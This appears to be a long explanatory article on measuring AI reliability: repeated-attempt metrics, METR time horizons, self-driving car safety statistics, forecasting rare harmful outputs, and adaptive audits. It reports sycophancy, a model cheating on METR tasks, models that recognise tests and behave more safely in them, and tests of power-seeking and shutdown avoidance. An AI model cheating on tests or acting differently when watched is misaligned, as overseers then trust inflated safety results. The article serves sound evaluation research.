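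She could ask one question twice more, each time in a new chat so that earlier answers don't influence the new one. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and she can notice this even if she knows nothing about the subject. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can repeat a mistake, and a system that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Inconsistency is common enough to be worth looking for. States United's *AI and Elections*, another study from before the midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave inconsistent and incomplete answers to common voter questions, even as their accuracy improved.

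At least one of the repeats should change the wording. AISI research published in April 2026 found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. So the user might first write that she is fairly sure her landlord can keep the deposit, and then, in a new chat, that she is fairly sure he can't. If the chatbot agrees with her both times, she has evidence that its answer depends on her stated opinion, even if she doesn't know the law.

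In a seventh exchange, she could test for flattery more directly by asking for an opinion on a piece of writing or a plan that she presents as her own and knows has a serious flaw. If a candid adviser would miss or excuse the flaw 5% of the time and a sycophantic one 70% of the time, praise is 14 times as likely from the sycophantic one. Her excellent business plan could not have produced such strong evidence, because both advisers would have had reason to praise it.

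That leaves three exchanges for varying the length. She could split a request across two messages, saving an important detail for the second, then put the complete request in a fresh chat and compare the results. If the chatbot ignores the late detail or fits it in badly, she should expect more trouble in longer conversations. But if both results are good, she has learned almost nothing about how the chatbot behaves after two hundred messages, because two are a very mild test.

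The results apply to the product, language and settings she used. De la Fuente and colleagues asked every question without an account or any earlier conversation, whereas most people's chatbots draw on saved details and past chats. She should therefore test the chatbot as she will use it, except for the repeats that need a clean start, and test it again after a major update. If a single answer matters a great deal, such as her ballot deadline, she would do better to spend the time looking it up on the election office's website.

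## If a system succeeds once, will it succeed again?

A chatbot can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong in a new chat, even if nothing has changed. A language model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. The software picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If "Tuesday" has a 90% chance and "Wednesday" 10%, about one user in ten will read "Wednesday", and the rest of the answer will build on it.

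Developers can often turn this randomness off by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever they could, and still found that agents succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. Part of the reason is that computers usually round numbers as they add them, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order in which a server adds its numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one the model picks.

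### Scoring repeated attempts

Testers summarise repeated attempts in three ways. *Pass@1* is the success rate on a single attempt, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a system succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 99.99%, and its chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4) is 66%. A company could therefore truthfully describe the same system as almost perfect or as failing at least one of four attempts about a third of the time.

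Tau-bench (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. It tests AI agents with simulated customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. A company can't have an agent handle a real refund four times and keep the best result, so it needs a high pass^k. A programmer whose tests show whether code works can run an agent four times and keep a version that passes, so pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is a fair measure for her.

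Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible selections of k runs would contain only successes, or at least one:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Suppose an agent succeeds in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Five of these contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%, and all 15 contain at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average. Six runs give only a rough estimate for any one task, so testers average over many tasks.

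That average can describe very different systems. Suppose one agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, and another has a 10% chance of failing each time it tries any task. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but the first has a pass^4 of 90% and the second only 66%. Someone who tries each task once can't tell the two agents apart. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft prefer failures that recur on the same tasks, because engineers can find and repair them.

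The chance that a second attempt succeeds, given that the first did, is pass^2 divided by pass^1. This is 100% for the agent that always fails the same tasks and 90% for the other.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on a real agent that ran 87 tasks five times each and passed 19% of the runs. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed 12 every time. Those counts imply that after one success, another run of the same task would have succeeded about 79–86% of the time. A single success was thus good evidence that the agent would pass the same task again, but it failed each of the other 12 tasks at least once, and a single test could have recorded any of them as a success.

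In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 always completed 44 of them, never completed 77, and had mixed results on the other 386. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20, the chance of completing a task in all 20 attempts, was 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47%, so most of its successes were evidently on tasks it could do almost every time.

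### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google in November 2026, tests whether leading models get easy questions right every time. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers started with mistakes that had gone viral, which are a selected sample of model behaviour, and wrote new questions of similar kinds.

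The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original and three variants, which change things like names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. At least three out of four people had solved each original without tools. The researchers gave each of 18 models every prompt six times, also without tools, and calculated a "family pass^4", the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts when it tries each of a family's four prompts four times.

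| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 (all 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. If a model had a 97% chance of succeeding on each attempt and its failures were independent, its chance of 16 successes would be 0.97^16, or about 61%. The five models did much better because their failures were concentrated on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and the others right nearly every time.

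Failures clustered much less within families. The top five models had an average pass^4 of 95.5% on a single prompt. If success on one variant were independent of success on the others, their family score would be about 0.955^4, or 83%, close to the actual 85.8%. So a model that fails one version of a question will often answer the other three correctly. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in 11 of 324.

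Someone with time for four questions learns more by varying the question than by repeating it. An average top-five model has a 4.5% chance of making an error when given one of these prompts four times, and up to a 12% chance when given each of the four versions once. Asking a different company's chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because models from different companies tended to fail on the same prompt.

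Reliability also depends on a system's settings. With less time to reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on single attempts fell by three percentage points, but its family score fell by 18, from 92.4% to 74.3%. More reasoning helped much less with pictures, and visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

These scores don't estimate how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, which makes comparisons between the models fairer, but the questions are still not typical.

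The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 91% of the final original questions correctly, a lower share than the top models got right on single attempts across the exam, and nobody was asked the same question 16 times. Some of the consistent failures may also be faults in the exam, since a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. Another AI model checked the answers marked wrong and rated about 3% as possibly defensible, so faults in the exam probably explain only a few of the failures.

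### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Repeating a task tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Getting the same result from the same task | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Coping with changed conditions | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, tools that failed |
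| Predictability | Knowing when it is likely to be wrong | Asking the agent how confident it was, then comparing that with the result |
| Safety | Avoiding harmful violations of the rules | Having a language model check the record of each run |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the airline part of tau-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

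Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with a moderate improvement on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents usually handled tool failures, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways.

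The slow rise depends partly on how the researchers calculate their scores. Their consistency measure for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it in 80% of runs, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although most users would call that an improvement. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure separate from accuracy, and this is one, but it doesn't measure how often a system does what it should. Pass^4 for the same agent would rise from 0% to 41%. Most models were also already near the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, which left little room for progress.

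Newer results are more encouraging. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@4 on Google's exam stayed at 98% while the family score rose from 83% to 92%, so nearly all the improvement was in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found something similar when AI systems diagnosed software failures. Switching from Luna to a stronger model, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three tries by only two to seven percentage points, but it cut the share solved on some tries and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%.

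Harder tasks still produce large gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) but 77.1% on pass^3 (success in all three). The test had only 17 tasks, so the exact figures could easily have been different. The claim that reliability has barely improved was reasonable for the models Rabanser and colleagues tested, but it no longer holds for every kind of task.

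### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that plans a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step goes wrong independently with probability e, and errors can't be corrected, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, the same formula as for a failure-free run.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
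| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step as another can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but a ten-step demonstration would hardly reveal the difference.

This model is too pessimistic about agents that can recover. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The experiments with failing tools suggest that agents recover from some problems. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, yet most models lost little accuracy. If 20% of tool calls failed and every failure were fatal, an agent would complete a task with ten calls at most 11% of the time.

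When a tool fails, it usually returns an error message, so the agent knows that something has gone wrong. The agent gets no such message when it misreads a date or picks the wrong customer's account. The models that Laban and Hayashi tested in long conversations similarly kept building on an early wrong guess. Retrying also does little good if the agent consistently fails the same step, and it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

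### What a time horizon says about reliability

Agents divide up their work differently, so counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the success rate to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both refer to the human expert's time, not to how long the agent can work.

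GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in the forum post *tdko's Shortform*. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or 44 minutes. The real gap was wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for an AI.

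In METR's results for individual tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, its overall success rate would be 50%, but its chance of succeeding on a second attempt at the same task would be 83% after a success and 17% after a failure. A user who has seen it complete one two-hour task has therefore learned much more about that task than about the next one.

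Even 80% is low for unsupervised work, because an agent with that success rate has only an 11% chance of completing ten such tasks without a failure. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Fitting a curve of the type METR uses to GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. Assuming a constant error rate and starting from the 50% horizon gives two minutes. Both estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the test data.

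Choosing shorter tasks may not improve reliability much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. A three-minute task may therefore be nearly as risky to delegate as a 25-minute one.

Horizon estimates for the newest models have become very uncertain. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure,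 71 if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

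Data from companies' own work suggest much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation from benchmark scores that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply a real figure of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement. Real assignments can also be impossible as written. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

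Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI also says its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If both figures are roughly right, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, but is well below 100% even for short ones. On these figures, an agent would fail at about one in five 15-minute jobs, although a manager who had watched it finish a three-hour job might reasonably expect it to handle them all.

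## Can a small test predict rare failures in wide use?

A company might check 1,000 of a chatbot's answers before release and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if the chatbot gives a billion answers, a fault that spoils one in a million will cause about 1,000 failures. Statisticians and AI researchers have found several ways to learn more from a small test. Each relies on an assumption beyond the data, and if that assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong.

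### Using what engineers believed beforehand

An ordinary confidence bound doesn't account for how a car was built, though the manufacturer usually knows something relevant, such as that it has thoroughly checked the car's separate safety subsystem. A Bayesian calculation can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. The assessor has to make up the missing details, which can decide the result when a test contains few failures or none.

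*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, the assessor states only three numbers: the engineers' target failure rate ε, the probability θ that the car achieves it, and a lower limit on any car's failure rate, since tyres can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many complete sets of beliefs fit these numbers, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

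Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst case involves just two possible failure rates. After a run without failures, the car either only just achieves the goal, with probability θ, or is only just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. A car that is slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by testing. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than p is therefore at least

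θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In their main example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% sure they achieved it. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study. But if the assessor is only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

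The reduction in required miles depends on the 90% being accurate. If only half of the cars verified in this way achieve the goal, 69 million miles without a death justify 68% confidence instead of 95%. The record of earlier cars is unlikely to show whether the 90% is accurate, because confirming that even one of them had achieved the goal would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The method also cannot support a claim of a rate below ε if the assessor has no belief about such rates, however many miles the cars drive.

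After a single death, the method requires many more miles of testing. The most pessimistic assumption is now that cars that meet the goal are almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not one of them. Under the general formula, even the assessor who began 90% sure would need about 1.6 billion miles to reach the same conclusion. An ordinary confidence bound would require about 435 million.

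Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no road testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because her confidence in the engineering goal applied to the old version, and she has a one in five doubt that it carries over to the new one. The same calculation applies when the cars move to a new city.

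### Making danger more common than it is

Engineers can also need fewer test miles if they test dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and then correct the results for the difference. This method, called *importance sampling*, is the usual basis of accelerated testing.

Suppose one overtaking driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously close, and a self-driving car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is two per million overtakes, so engineers would have to simulate about 5 million to see ten crashes. If they make half of the simulated drivers cut in dangerously, 1,000 overtakes are enough, because about 500 will be dangerous and about ten will end in a crash. Dangerous cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in this test as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of one:

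(10 × 1/5,000) / 1,000 = 2 per million

As with staged edge cases, the figure of one in 10,000 has to come from outside the test. If one driver in 2,000 really cuts in that way, the car will crash ten times per million overtakes, but the engineers will still calculate two, however many simulations they run.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of self-driving cars in simulated highway traffic. Every second, each surrounding car either changes lanes to the left or right or picks one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. Most of these cars choose each manoeuvre as often as human drivers recorded in Michigan did. At critical moments, one car near the self-driving car becomes more likely to do something dangerous. The researchers report that this test is as accurate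 as one in ordinary simulated traffic, with several orders of magnitude less driving.

Tests that use importance sampling change few actions because each run's weight is the product of the corrections for those changes. If a test doubles the chance of each of 20 separate actions, the weights of two runs can differ by a factor of a million, and a few heavily weighted runs can determine the whole estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex traffic. Altering one car at a time works because most serious crashes involve only one or two vehicles.

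Feng and colleagues used only recordings from highways in dry weather and daylight, so their simulation cannot give a crash rate for a wet night in a city. Human drivers may also behave differently around a car that is visibly driving itself. Researchers can partly check whether simulated drivers behave like real ones by comparing the number and types of crashes in simulated and real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that its simulated traffic matches real traffic on both.

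Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) want independent testers to run such a simulation before any large deployment. Their *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* pairs it with fixed exercises like those in a human driving test. Testers could do this without knowing how the car's software works, but they would need good data on how people drive wherever the company plans to operate.

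### Extrapolating from near misses

In a single try, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will usually look the same as one that always refuses. They differ in their *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer to a given prompt shows a specified unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test, much as an airline can learn about its crash risk from near misses.

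In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast how high they will go in a much larger one. The method has five steps:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
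2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Rank the scores. About one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores, and fit a straight line through the ten highest.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. Read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

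The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, for which the plot in step 4 becomes nearly straight at high scores:

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

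If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| One prompt in ... | has at least this chance of a bad answer | Source |
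|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no bad answers. Yet the worst of a million prompts is forecast to produce a bad answer about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and had it answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so typical prompts determined the forecast for the extreme ones. The table shows the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high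 or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, harmful instructions | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

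The straight line was clearly more accurate than the bell curve, and it made fewer of the dangerous errors. It underestimated the highest probability for harmful instructions 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference, but a developer could not count on the probabilities being that small.

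Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability went from as few as 100 prompts to as many as 90,000, or about three orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output went up to 500,000 prompts, but Jones and colleagues simulated the larger numbers by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts for each substance. They expect the line to extend further, but they did not check any forecast across six orders of magnitude, the distance from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion.

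### Where the line breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The plot has to stay straight up to the number of prompts in use, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a kind that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of that kind, so the line would not account for it, but ten billion prompts in use would include about 100.

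In a test on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the forecast of the highest probability that a model would start its reply with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models. These prompts are more natural than the generated ones in the original experiments, but the test covers only one mild behaviour in open models of modest size.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until a line fitted to a small sample of prompts correctly predicts the scores in a larger one. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecast to about a third in a small model while barely changing its other answers. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to score better without becoming safer, for example by producing the unwanted output later in its reply. They recommend checking it with measurements that were not used in training.

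Elicitation probabilities are themselves hard to estimate. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead count any harmful answer. Like the driving researchers, they use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the unaltered model, but it requires access to the model's internals.

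Their results also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable words. When the researchers let it choose words at random in the usual way and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test with only one wording of each request could also easily miss failures. One request for ways to spread xenophobia had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, but a reworded version had a 19% chance.

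Angell and colleagues then used a sample of prompts to accurately forecast the worst case among prompts they had held back. But all the prompts were rewordings of the same 309 requests, 25 versions of each, and the researchers split them at random. Nearly every request in the held-back set therefore also appeared in the sample in different words, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when users ask for something new.

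Another approach breaks a tiny probability into larger ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an absurdly long one, the chance of an absurdly long answer is one in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate such chances with as few as 200 prompts, and without access to a model's internals, by concentrating on variations of the prompts that have already produced the longest answers. However, a second language model defines the pool of prompts, and the estimates change substantially with a different one. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often something will happen in use.

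### Auditors who keep searching

Good testers usually choose their next question based on earlier answers. If a chatbot makes a mistake about the dose of a medicine, they ask it more questions about doses. They also stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid for this kind of testing, because a tester who recalculates the result after every answer will eventually find a "significant" failure even in a system that meets the required standard.

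Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the standard is 90% accuracy on every kind of question. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each question, she picks a kind on which she suspects the chatbot does badly, and bets on a mistake. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 4, and a right one cuts it to two-thirds. If the chatbot is exactly 90% accurate, she breaks even on average:

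0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

If it is more accurate than that, she loses. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 against a chatbot that meets the standard is at most 5%, however she picks the questions and whenever she stops. Three wrong answers among the first five would leave her with $28, enough to conclude that the chatbot falls short of the standard on some kind of question.

In one experiment, an automated auditor tested an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes, such as whether they have stable housing. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the researchers' 83% standard, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor had no access to the categories, but it learned to pick most of its cases from the ones where the system was weak. Across the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as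 few as 20 cases.

Passing an audit proves less than failing one. To declare a pass, the auditor bets that her search will not find a failing kind of question. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before she has used up a budget of cases fixed in advance. Even then, the pass certifies only that this search did not find a failing kind. It comes closer to certifying the whole system as the budget grows, but only if her method is sure to find a failing kind eventually if one exists. In the experiments, auditors who could not adapt often passed systems with a real weakness.

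The audit also covers only failures that affect a large enough share of questions. Zhou and colleagues looked for groups that made up at least 5% of all questions. Suppose a chatbot gets every question about one drug interaction wrong, and these are 0.1% of all questions. Even on a 5% group that contained all of them, the chatbot would be 98% accurate if it answered the rest correctly, so it would pass. The auditor also has to sample each group from questions that real users ask. If she writes the questions herself, the result applies only to the kind of question she writes.

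### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may fail for a language model because, unlike a brake, it can respond to signs in the test question that nobody really needs the answer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how obvious these signs are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the signs were crude, such as questions worded like an exam or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

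A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working. In alignment tests, which look for deception and similar misconduct, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks isn't reassuring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%, yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that recognition was becoming rarer.

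It is less clear how a model's awareness of being tested affects its test results. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), several studies have found that models which say they are being tested also refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. This may partly be because blatantly harmful requests are both easy to recognise as tests and easy to refuse. Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested are better evidence, and these alterations do change how often the model complies with harmful requests.

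Other experiments have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. In another, on open models, stating that a prompt was a test had little effect on the results. In a third, models trained on documents describing how safety tests work then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Recognizing a test therefore seems able to distort its result, but nobody can yet say by how much for a given model and test.

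If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 conversations that it classifies as real, and one in 10,000 that it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, testers will measure a rate of about one in 9,200. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, users will experience a rate of about one in 1,050, nearly nine times as high. Extrapolating from the test would therefore underestimate failures in real use, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct the error.

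### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues build their test from real conversations that people had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of how often users will see them, and the company can check the forecast after release.

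These tests are also much harder for the new model to recognise. By all three of the researchers' measures, how often it showed signs of recognising a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

Researchers studied whether a simulation could predict how often a model misbehaves in real use, analysing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the data from real use. Forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. On the subset that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts.

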